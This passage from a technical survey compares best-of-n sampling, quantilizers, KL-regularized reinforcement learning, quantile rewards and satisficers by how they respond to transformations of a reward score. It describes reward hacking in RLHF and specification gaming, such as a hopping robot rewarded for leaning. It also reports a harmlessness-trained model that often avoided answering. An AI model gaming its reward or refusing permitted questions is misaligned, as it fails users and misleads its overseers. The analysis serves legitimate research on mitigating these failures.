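Suppose ties and repeated draws are so rare that we can ignore them. Then u = F(x) is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference distribution and has density nuⁿ⁻¹ under best-of-n. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), or log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. Under this density log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

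log n − (n − 1)/n.

It depends on n alone. For n = 10 it is about 1.40, and for n = 1,000 about 5.91.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. In the running example with n = 2, the formula gives 0.193 and the true divergence is 0.174. The gap widens as n grows. The formula grows without limit, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.39, which is the divergence of picking d every time.

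If no reply has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1, in which case the n draws are unlikely to include the same reply twice. Long replies often meet this condition, but one-word answers don't. Once n times the probability of the highest-scoring reply is much larger than 1, the error grows roughly like the logarithm of that product.

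Tied scores cause the same problem even when every reply is rare. If a test passes half of a model's replies and fails the rest, best-of-n only moves probability from the failing half to the passing half, so its divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however many different replies there are.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* to limit how far an agent can exploit flaws in its objective. The agent samples an action from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, ranked by the objective, in proportion to the action's probability in that distribution. In *New paper*, its announcement of the idea, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a system that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by spreading another deadly illness. If the reference distribution reflects what people are likely to do, it gives such a plan very little probability,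 and a quantilizer can raise that probability only by a limited factor.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives an exact definition that handles an option lying partly inside the top fraction q. Let M be the lowest score such that options scoring above M have a total probability of at most q under the reference distribution. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each option above M by 1/q, gives any remaining probability to the option at M, and never picks an option below M. If several options tie at M, the definition orders them arbitrarily.

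In the running example with q = 1/2, M is 1, and options c and d each get probability 1/2, leaving none for b. With q = 0.4, M is 2, so d gets 0.625 and c gets the remaining 0.375. Squaring the scores leaves M at 1 in the first case and raises it from 2 to 4 in the second, but the probabilities stay the same. M is a score that the procedure finds from the ranking, so transforming the scores transforms M in the same way. Setting q to 1 gives the reference distribution, and as q approaches 0 the quantilizer approaches argmax over the options with nonzero probability under the reference distribution.

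A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. For options above M, this follows directly from the definition. The options at or above M have a total reference probability of at least q, so the probability left for the option at M is also at most 1/q times its reference probability.

The cap limits harm that the objective leaves out. Let h(x) be any nonnegative measure of harm, whether or not the designer knows about it. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the reference distribution. In MIRI's examples, expected harm rises at most tenfold when q = 0.1 and at most a hundredfold when q = 0.01. The guarantee is weak if the reference distribution often leads to disaster.

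Best-of-n also has a cap, because its factor is a sum of n terms, none above 1, so no option becomes more than n times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap but selects higher-ranked options on average. Without ties, its average option outranks a fraction 1 − 1/(2n) of the reference distribution, compared with n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. With a cap of 10, these figures are 95% and 91%. But the quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/q), which is about 2.30 here, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10. A quantilizer limited to a divergence of 1.40 has q of about 0.25, and its average option outranks only 88% of the reference distribution. Which procedure selects higher-ranked options for a given departure from the reference distribution therefore depends on whether departure is measured by the cap or by KL divergence.

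### Why the cap makes scale irrelevant

Among all distributions that make no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the quantilizer maximizes the expected value of every increasing function of the score. Maximizing expected value usually requires knowing how far apart the scores are, but under this cap their order is enough.

To see why, take any score t and let P(s ≥ t) be the chance that a draw from the reference distribution reaches it. Under the cap, a distribution can reach t with probability at most min(P(s ≥ t)/q, 1). The quantilizer attains this bound for every t. If t is above M, the quantilizer multiplies the reference probability of every option that reaches t by the full factor of 1/q. If t is at or below M, every option that the quantilizer can pick reaches t. The quantilizer is therefore at least as likely to reach each score level as any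 other distribution allowed by the cap, so its expected value is at least as high for every increasing function of the score.

With a cap of 2 in the running example, no option can have a probability above 1/2. The best choice puts 1/2 on d and 1/2 on c, for an expected score of 2.5, or 6.5 if the scores are squared. Because the cap limits the probability of d, the agent never has to decide how much probability of c to give up for more of d.

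Replacing the cap with a penalty makes the reward's scale matter again. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) maximizes expected reward minus a penalty on any probability above M times the reference probability, where M is now the cap. The penalty per unit of excess probability equals the highest possible reward. Moving a unit of probability can never gain more reward than this, so exceeding the cap never improves the objective, and the paper proves that the best policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/M.

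In the running example with M = 2, the penalty is 3 per unit of excess probability. Always picking d scores 3 but has an excess probability of 1/2, so its net value is 1.5, while the quantilizer's is 2.5. Squaring the scores should raise the penalty to 9, which makes the net values 4.5 and 6.5. If the penalty stays at 3 after squaring, always picking d has a net value of 7.5 and beats the quantilizer.

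Choosing q also takes more than the order of the scores. Carey studies an agent whose true performance is its explicit score plus a hidden term that the designer left out. Suppose the hidden term is never positive and averages at least −k under the reference distribution. A quantilizer's expected performance is then at least its expected score minus k/q. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same maximum probability ratio to the reference distribution can guarantee more, so a quantilizer with the right q gives the best guarantee.

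With k = 0.6, the best guarantee in the running example is 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, at q = 1/2. If we square the scores but not the hidden costs, the guarantee is 5.3 at q = 1/2 and 6.6 at q = 1/4, so the best quantilizer now always picks d. The guarantee subtracts hidden costs from scores, so both have to be in the same units.

The guarantee also requires the hidden term to have an upper limit. Carey shows that if the term has neither an upper nor a lower limit, only copying the reference distribution guarantees anything. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, either copying or pure maximization gives the best guarantee.

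Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading scores, training each one to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. In all three tasks, agents that maximized the misleading score did so at the expense of the real task, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of all demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. It had only 380 recorded games, so a small q left very few to learn from, which may partly explain the worse result.

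### Averages inside the score

Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, so transforming the outcomes' utilities before averaging can change its choice. Suppose the reference distribution gives probability 1/2 to taking c for certain and 1/2 to a coin flip between a and d. With q = 1/2, the quantilizer takes c, but if we square the outcomes' utilities, it switches to the coin flip, as an expected-value maximizer does. Ranking actions by the median or another fixed quantile of utility, as in Rostek's theory, would prevent this reversal.

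When best-of-n averages scores from several reward models, applying an increasing transformation to every model's scores can change which reply it picks, just as it can change the choice of an agent that adds up its scores on several goals. Ranking replies by their lowest score from any model avoids this if the same transformation is applied to every model's scores, but rescaling only one model's scores can still change which reply wins.

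A procedure that instead selects on a single noisy reading of each option is invariant to strictly increasing maps of the readings, but it no longer favors the option with the best average. The *cross-entropy method* repeatedly samples solutions, keeps a top percentage and shifts its sampling distribution towards the ones it kept. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when evaluations are noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of each solution's results instead of the expected value.

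Suppose half of the sampled solutions always read 2, like c, and the other half read 0 or 3 with equal probability. If the method keeps the top quarter of the readings, it keeps only 3s, and therefore only risky solutions, although these average 1.5, which is less than 2. If it keeps the top three quarters each time, repeated rounds move it towards the safe solution. Squaring the readings changes neither result. The percentage kept determines how the method treats risk, much as τ does for an agent that maximizes a quantile.

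### Judging best-of-n by expected reward

A procedure may be invariant to monotone transformations of its objective even when the metric researchers use to judge that objective is not. Suppose the true rewards of a, b, c and d are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a reward model outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9. Best-of-n makes the same choices with this reward model as with the true rewards, but the model's mean squared error of 10 would make it look almost useless.

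Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, evaluate best-of-n by its expected true reward. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum R, and they write ε for the reward model's root mean squared error on replies from the reference distribution. They compare best-of-n with some better policy. The *coverage* coefficient C is the ratio of a reply's probability under that policy to its probability under the reference distribution, averaged over the policy's replies. C is large when good replies are rare under the reference distribution.

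Up to constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

RC/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good reply, but the second term rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a reply that the reward model badly overrates. With the best n and with R and C fixed, the bound shrinks like ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n cannot beat this rate, while a different algorithm achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n matches the faster rate under the stricter assumption that no single reply is more than a moderate number of times likelier under the better policy than under the policy being sampled.

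Their alternative algorithm loses ordinal invariance. It penalizes the *chi-squared divergence*, which is based on squared changes in the probability ratios. The resulting policy multiplies each reference probability by (s − λ)/β, or by 0 if that is negative, where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1 in the running example, a, b, c and d get probabilities 0, 1/12, 4/12 and 7/12. After the scores are squared, d gets probability 1. Changing β can't restore the old probabilities, because they rose equally from b to c and from c to d, which requires equal gaps in score, and squaring makes those gaps unequal.

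Huang and colleagues also ran both algorithms on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. With a small language model, a weak reward model and 8,192 samples per question, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school-level math problems by 5.61% relative to the language model alone, while their algorithm raised it by 0.87%. With the largest of their four reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.12% and their algorithm raised it by 12.44%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because each answer was either right or wrong, in which case their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

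### Judging best-of-n by win rate

Sriraman and Block replace both measures with ordinal ones. A policy's *win rate* is the probability that its reply has a higher true reward than a reply from the reference distribution, with ties counting as half. A reward model's *pairwise error* is its average error in judging which of two replies from the reference distribution has the higher true reward. Choosing the wrong reply counts as 1, and mistaking a tie for a win, or a win for a tie, counts as 1/2. Strictly increasing maps change neither measure, so the reward model with outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9 has a pairwise error of zero.

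If the reward model ranks all replies correctly and there are no ties, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), the chance that the best of n + 1 independent draws is among the first n. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit in general. In the running example with n = 2, the win rate is about 0.656, just below the limit of 0.667.

For an imperfect reward model with pairwise error e, Sriraman and Block again prove a bound with two terms. The first falls as n grows and measures how much of the better policy's probability exceeds roughly n times the reference probability. The second is n·e, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no algorithm with the same access can guarantee a much smaller bound, so a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This lower bound assumes that no single reply has positive probability under the reference distribution,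 which idealizes a model with many possible replies.

The two results are consistent. If every reply is simply right or wrong, the win rate is 1/2 plus half the difference in accuracy between the policy and the reference distribution, so the two standards rank policies the same way. They can rank them differently when some mistakes are much worse than others.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 from the reference distribution is a disaster that the reward model ranks first, and all the model's other comparisons are correct. The model's pairwise error is about 0.002. Best-of-10 picks a disaster about 1% of the time, which lowers its win rate from about 0.91 to 0.90, no matter how bad the disaster is. If a disaster lowers the reward by a million points, the expected reward falls by about 10,000. Sriraman and Block prove in general that when rewards have no upper limit, the pairwise error can be arbitrarily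 small while the loss in expected reward is arbitrarily large. Squared error would be large here, because it grows with the square of the mistake.

Pairwise error can also overstate how much a reward model's errors matter. Sriraman and Block describe a case in which many replies are almost equally good and small errors in the reward model scramble their order. The pairwise error is then large, even though the squared error is tiny and choosing the wrong reply loses little reward.

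Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more natural standard, since people usually train and test reward models on comparisons, and numerical rewards based on such data may have no meaning beyond their order. This argument is persuasive when the question is which of two replies users prefer. It is much less persuasive when rare replies can do serious harm, because the size of the harm matters even if nobody collected data that measure it.

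Under both standards, best-of-n can get worse when n is too large. In the disaster example, best-of-1,000 picks a disaster about 63% of the time, and its win rate falls to about 0.37. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw N replies and return a random one from the top N/M, rounded up, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M. If N is no larger than M, this is ordinary best-of-n. For larger N, M still limits the probability ratios, so the guarantee improves as N grows. The designer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common.

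The reward model's own scores can't show when n is too large. If a single reply scores no higher than a given level with probability F, the winner of n replies does so with probability Fⁿ, which never rises as n grows. The winner's average score therefore never falls, and the same holds for any increasing function of the score. On 1,319 school-level math problems with 512 stored replies each, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the winner's score kept rising with n for three language models, while accuracy peaked and then fell. They estimate the true value of each n from logged data that contain one observed reward per prompt. One of their rules chooses the n whose improvement over the reference model has the highest lower confidence bound, and falls back to n = 1 if none of these bounds is positive.

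## Boltzmann policies and KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Best-of-n has to draw and score n replies every time someone uses the model. Training can instead change the model itself, so that a single draw already favors high-scoring replies. The standard method is *KL-regularized reinforcement learning*, which looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[s(x)] − β · KL(π‖p).

Here E_π[s(x)] is the average score of the policy's choices, p is the reference distribution, and β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from p. The second term is a regularizer, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter.

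### The optimal policy

Define a policy π* by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the score:

π*(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(s(x)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(x) = β log(π*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, p cancels:

E_π[s(x)] − β · KL(π‖p) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

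The term β log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so π* is the only optimum. Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove the result this way in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. The formula is known as *exponential tilting*, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces how researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language modeling each rediscovered it.

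If the reference distribution gives all k options the same probability, π* is a *Boltzmann policy* with temperature β, meaning that π*(x) is proportional to exp(s(x)/β). A policy's divergence from the uniform distribution is log k minus its entropy, a measure of its randomness, so π* maximizes average score plus β times entropy. Liu (2026) notes in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses a uniform reference, while language model fine-tuning uses the pretrained model.

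In a task with several steps, the policy at each step has the same form, but the score of an action must include the value of what follows. Liu defines this score, the *soft Q-value*, as the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, where a state's value is β log Z at that state. This extra term is unnecessary when a language model receives one score for a complete reply, because each reply can be treated as a single action.

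### Which transformations leave the policy unchanged

For any two options, exponential tilting gives the odds

π*(x)/π*(y) = p(x)/p(y) · exp((s(x) − s(y))/β).

In the running example at temperature 1, d is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as c. Squaring the scores widens the gap between c and d from 1 to 5, which makes d about 148 times as likely as c. The probability of d rises from 0.644 to 0.993.

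With β fixed, a transformation g preserves all the odds only if g(s) − g(t) = s − t for every pair of scores, so g can only add a constant. The constant can differ between prompts, because the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1 separately. Multiplying all scores by a > 0 has the same effect as dividing β by a. If the factor differs between prompts, no single change to β can offset it, because all prompts share one β.

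The policy stops depending on the reward's scale at the extremes of the temperature β. It approaches argmax as β approaches zero and the reference distribution as β grows.

A strictly increasing transformation can even remove the optimum. Dymetman requires Z to be finite. It always is with finitely many options, and it is finite for every β if the scores are normally distributed. But if we replace each of these normal scores s by exp(s), Z becomes infinite for every β and the objective has no upper limit. This happens because the exponential weights in Z grow faster in the upper tail than the probabilities shrink.

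### Replacing the penalty with a budget

Instead of choosing β, a designer can set a limit on the divergence and maximize the average score within it. The solution is the tilted policy whose divergence equals the limit. If another policy within the limit had a higher average score, it would also do better on the penalized objective, which is impossible. (If the limit is loose enough to allow argmax, argmax is the solution.)

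Multiplying the scores by a positive factor doesn't change the family of tilted policies, only which β produces which member. A fixed budget therefore selects the same policy before and after, so the procedure is invariant to all positive affine maps. It is still not invariant to squaring. At temperature 1, the policy for the original scores has a divergence of 0.439 from the reference distribution. After squaring, a temperature of about 3.76 gives the same divergence:

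| Option | Original scores, temperature 1 | Squared scores, temperature 1 | Squared scores, same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.062 |
| b | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| c | 0.237 | 0.007 | 0.179 |
| d | 0.644 | 0.993 | 0.678 |

In the last column, the best option has more probability, but so does the worst. After squaring, the gap between a and b is small compared with the other gaps, so the policy gains little by avoiding a in particular.

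Researchers often train a model at each of several values of β and plot performance against divergence. These plots remove the effect of multiplying all scores by a constant, so any remaining difference between two reward transformations must come from their curvature, different scaling across prompts, or the training process.

### Rewards with only two values

In many tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, so the reward takes only two values, as in games that end only in a win or a loss. Every increasing map of the reward is then effectively affine, so it can change only how strongly training favors right answers.

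Suppose c and d are right and score 1, while a and b are wrong and score 0. At β = 1, the policy gives a right answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731. If we raise the score of right answers to 3, the probability rises to 0.953, and tripling β restores the original policy. With a fixed divergence budget, changing the score from 1 to 3 has no effect, so order alone determines the policy.

Tilting multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so their relative frequencies match those in the reference distribution. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, compare this with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it would say after seeing a sampled correct answer. The optimum of self-distillation also depends on how much seeing that answer raises the probability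 of each response, so it can favor correct answers that were already common.

The researchers simulated 100 actions in four equal blocks, two of which earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning with any positive KL penalty covered both rewarded blocks, while self-distillation collapsed to the block the reference distribution slightly favored. They add that reinforcement learning also tends to concentrate on fewer answers in practice, although its optimum does not require this.

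### Best-of-n as a tilted policy

Best-of-n is itself a KL-regularized optimum, for a reward based on rank. Without ties, best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of x by the factor n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ from the previous section, where F(x) is the rank of x under the reference distribution. Since

F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = exp((n − 1) · log F(x)),

this is exponential tilting with reward log F(x) and β = 1/(n − 1). The normalizing factor agrees as well. F(x) is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference distribution, so Z is the integral of uⁿ⁻¹ over that range, which is 1/n. Best-of-10, for instance, has β = 1/9.

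The logarithm is needed because exponentiating it gives a power. Tomihari and Sato apply the same step to a different reward, the logarithm of the model's own probability for a reply. The optimum then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1.

In the running example, two draws can return the same option, so tilting by log F does not exactly match best-of-n. With n = 2, tilting by log F gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, whereas best-of-2 gives d a probability of 7/16. Counting ties as half fixes this. Let F⁻(x) be the probability that a reference draw scores lower than x, and let C(x) be F⁻(x) plus half the probability that the draw ties with x. For the four options, C is 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and tilting by log C with β = 1 gives exactly the best-of-2 probabilities. This works for any reference distribution when n = 2, because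 F² − (F⁻)² = (F − F⁻)(F + F⁻) and C = (F + F⁻)/2, but it is only an approximation for larger n.

With raw scores, KL-regularized training matches best-of-n exactly only if the score is an affine function of log F, though the match can be close in other cases. Balasundaram and Rameshwar study long replies scored by an average over their parts. If n grows exponentially with the length and β has the matching value, the per-token divergence between the two policies becomes negligible. Training with a fixed β is still not invariant, because transforming the scores changes the matching β.

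### Training on quantiles

One way to make KL-regularized training depend only on the order of scores is to replace each score with its rank under the reference distribution before training. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this rank, C, as the reward and prove that no strictly increasing transformation of the original scores changes C. A policy's average value of C is its win rate against the reference distribution, so this training maximizes win rate minus β times the KL divergence.

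In the running example, the quantiles F are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 before and after squaring. Dividing them by β = 1/4 gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. These differ from the original scores only by a constant, so d gets probability 0.644 in both cases.

In practice, a designer estimates a reply's quantile by counting how many sampled reference replies to the same prompt score lower. This count depends only on the order of the scores, so training with a given seed is invariant even if the estimates are poor. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 reference replies per prompt. Their error bound implies that, with 95% probability, all the estimated quantiles for a prompt are within about 0.14 of the true ones.

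Using quantiles as scores also makes Z easy to compute. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, train a model on individual replies by moving log(π(x)/p(x)) towards its optimal value, s(x)/β − log Z. With ordinary scores, Z is very hard to estimate because rare high scores dominate the sum. Matrenok et al. calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples for normally distributed scores and β = 0.1. If the quantiles are uniform, Z is β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then makes a reply more likely only if it lies above about the 77th percentile.

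For small β, training on F is close to training on log F, because log u is approximately u − 1 when u is near 1. Matrenok and colleagues therefore interpret the optimum for F as approximating best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, the average quantile is 0.900 under this optimum and 0.917 under best-of-11, with KL divergences from the reference policy of 1.30 and 1.49. At β = 0.01, the divergences are 3.61 and 3.63. In their preliminary experiments, log F performed slightly worse than F.

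On LeetCode programming problems, programs written by an 8-billion-parameter model passed 20.9% of the tests on average before training with this method and 32.7% after it. A rival method that fits differences between raw rewards reached 26.1%, and one that learns from preferred and rejected replies reached 30.2%. The methods also differ in how they train, so these results don't isolate the effect of the quantiles.

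### What quantiles discard

Replacing raw scores with quantiles removes the differences in stakes between prompts. Suppose the replies to one prompt score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the replies to another score 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. With raw scores at temperature 1, the best reply gets probability 0.644 on the first prompt and 0.254 on the second, so training hardly changes the model on the second prompt. With quantiles and β = 1/4, the best reply gets 0.644 on both. If the small gaps on the second prompt are noise, that noise changes the model as much as a real difference would.

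Quantile training also ignores how much worse the worst replies are. At β = 0.1, it makes the lowest-ranked replies about 2,200 times less likely than under the reference policy, whether they score slightly or catastrophically below the next ones. Removing the overall level of the scores on a prompt makes no difference, because KL-regularized training on raw scores already ignores any constant added to all of them.

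Discarding the gaps between scores is easier to justify when those gaps are unreliable. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 replies to each of 10 prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied considerably from prompt to prompt. The gaps could still be accurate, because the quality of replies can vary more for some prompts than for others.

Matrenok and colleagues point out another loss, which grows as the model improves. Once the model is much better than the reference, almost all its replies have quantiles near 1, and those that beat every sampled reference reply get the same quantile. Their remedy is to replace the reference with the improved model and repeat the process.

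Monotone invariance also doesn't determine how to space the quantiles. A designer could train on F, log F or exp(10F), and all three would be invariant to monotone transformations of the original scores. Balashankar and colleagues show that the best choice depends on how people will use the model. For the trade-off between win rate and divergence, exp(10C) is nearly optimal if users will take the best of four replies, and −exp(−10C) is nearly optimal if attackers will draw four replies and exploit the worst. C itself is optimal when users take a single reply.

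They tested such transformations on models from Google's PaLM 2 family. Compared with the best rival method, the win rate for the best of several replies rose by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on summarization. On a harmlessness task, the win rate for the worst of several replies rose by up to 5%.

### A centered log-sigmoid

Other researchers have kept the reward model and the training method the same and changed only the transformation between them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one reply to another is the sigmoid σ of the difference between their scores. They call a reply good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference reply. To sample replies in proportion to their reference probability times their probability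 of being good, one should tilt with β = 1 and the reward

log σ(s − s_ref),

where s_ref is the score of the reference reply. This function is almost linear far below s_ref and almost flat far above it.

Suppose people would prefer one reply to the reference reply with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better reply against the other by about 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such replies apart. If it can't, training on raw scores makes large changes based on noise.

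They trained a small PaLM 2 model using reward models with 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, s_ref was the 85th percentile of scores for the prompt, estimated from 64 sampled replies. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The transformed version had a higher win rate at every level of divergence according to both judges, a prompted PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model.

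At a similar divergence, scores under the transformed version were also less spread out, with fewer very low and very high ones. The model's answers less often had features that the reward models scored too highly, such as list formatting or advice to consult a professional.

In an ablation on the helpfulness task, subtracting s_ref without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts for a constant added to all of a prompt's scores. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting s_ref did worse than using raw scores. Preference data determine each prompt's scores only up to an additive constant. This constant doesn't affect training on raw scores, but it determines which scores fall where a curved function such as the log-sigmoid flattens out.

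The transformation also improved best-of-n when Wang and colleagues summed the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Since best-of-n is invariant with a single score, this gain came from how the transformed scores combine. Suppose one reply beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both goals, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have almost the same total. After the transformation, tilting at β = 1 favors the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8.

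### Sigmoids and utility functions

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use σ(s − s_ref), averaged over several reference replies. The reward then stays between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, with PPO on about 33,000 examples, and had another language model compare its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below adjust for the length of the answers:

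| Transformation | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.00% |
| Rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| Centered log-sigmoid | 47.56% |
| Centered sigmoid | 70.81% |

The raw reward led to severe *reward hacking*, in which the reward model's scores kept rising while the answers got worse. The sigmoid prevented this, but so did rescaling by the minimum and maximum. Standardizing by the mean and standard deviation did not. At any given moment, these last two methods are both affine and differ only by an additive constant and a scale factor, which suggests that much of the benefit came from weaker optimization.

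Two more tests in the paper support this reading. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 without any transformation lowered the reward model's scores and improved the win rate, and capping the reward at a fixed value had a similar effect. Clipping may have failed because its limits move with the running mean, so they rise as the scores do.

Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid had little effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint saved during training. Its main benefit was to keep the win rate high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before the win rate falls. They found no clear benefit on another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and a smaller benefit with a training algorithm that does not estimate future rewards. They suspect that large rewards destabilize these estimates in PPO. If so, part of the gain comes from how training reaches the optimum, which a formula for the optimum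 cannot explain.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow the idea from economics that each additional unit of a good adds less utility. Their best transformation doubles scores below 0 and replaces a score s above 0 with log(s + 1). They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and transformed only the harmlessness score.

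Against a model trained on the untransformed sum, this model won 75% of the untied harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. A model trained with low scores doubled but without the logarithm won 65% and 60%, so flattening the high scores made little difference to the average of the two. A model trained with the logarithm but without the doubling won 88% of the untied harmlessness comparisons, though 82% of all comparisons were ties. It won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons because it often avoided answering. Doubling low harmlessness scores also gives harmlessness more weight in the sum, so a larger constant weight might have achieved some of the same gain.

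### A correct scale or a useful limit

These gains could arise because a transformation recovers the true value of each reply, or because it stops training from exploiting the reward model's errors. The results of Fu and colleagues mostly favor the second explanation, since an affine rescaling did nearly as well as the sigmoid and a stronger penalty also helped. The same log-sigmoid that did better at every divergence in one study failed to prevent reward hacking in the other, which would be surprising if it were the correct scale.

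Weaker optimization cannot explain everything, however. Wang and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence, where multiplying all the rewards by the same factor does not change the optimum. The transformation's curvature or its different treatment of different prompts must therefore have mattered, unless the transformation just made training work better. Their judges measured win rates, which ignore the size of each improvement and so favor a reward that stops rising once a reply is good enough. The result therefore supports that curvature for winning comparisons, but does not show whether it reflects how much better one reply is than another.

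How much a flattened reward limits training also depends on β. The factor of 1.01 for the replies with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 assumes β = 1. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main comparison, and at that value the optimum for the log-sigmoid reward would multiply the odds by about 6. The sigmoid gives nearly the same factor because the two functions have almost the same slope at high scores. Lowering β after flattening the top of the reward can therefore restore much of the pressure that the flattening was meant to remove.

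## Fixed satisficing thresholds and other settings in the objective's units

The strength β of a KL penalty is in the score's units, so rescaling the scores changes how strict the penalty is. Rescaling also changes how strict the threshold is for a *satisficer*, a procedure that accepts any option whose score reaches a fixed level. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed such procedures as a more realistic account of human choice than maximization. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, since offers arrive one at a time and the next may be worse.

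Satisficing can save much of the work of searching. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

### A threshold of 3

Simon's satisficer examines options in sequence and takes the first that meets its threshold. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) define a satisficer that chooses uniformly at random among the options that meet the threshold. They apply the threshold to expected utility, which equals the option's utility if its outcome is certain.

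With a threshold of 3, only d passes in the running example, so both versions choose d. After squaring the scores, c scores 4 and passes too. The random satisficer now picks c half the time, and the sequential one takes whichever of c and d it finds first. If we take square roots instead, the highest score is about 1.73 and nothing passes.

Even positive affine maps, which do not affect an expected-value maximizer's choice, can change the choice of a satisficer with a fixed threshold. Adding 1 to every score raises c to 3, and doubling every score raises it to 4, so c passes in both cases.

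The satisficer only checks whether each score reaches the threshold, so the gaps between scores don't matter. The map g(s) = s²/3 distorts the gaps in the same proportions as squaring, but it leaves a score of 3 unchanged, and only d passes. For a threshold t, the satisficer makes the same choice on every list of scores if g(s) ≥ t exactly when s ≥ t. A continuous, strictly increasing g meets this condition only if g(t) = t.

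### Moving the threshold with the scores

Simon represents satisficing by a pay-off of 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for all others. Let hₜ(s) be 1 if s ≥ t and 0 otherwise. For any strictly increasing g, g(s) ≥ g(t) exactly when s ≥ t, so

h_{g(t)}(g(s)) = hₜ(s).

If the threshold is transformed along with the scores, the same options therefore pass. In the example, squaring raises the threshold to 9, and only d passes.

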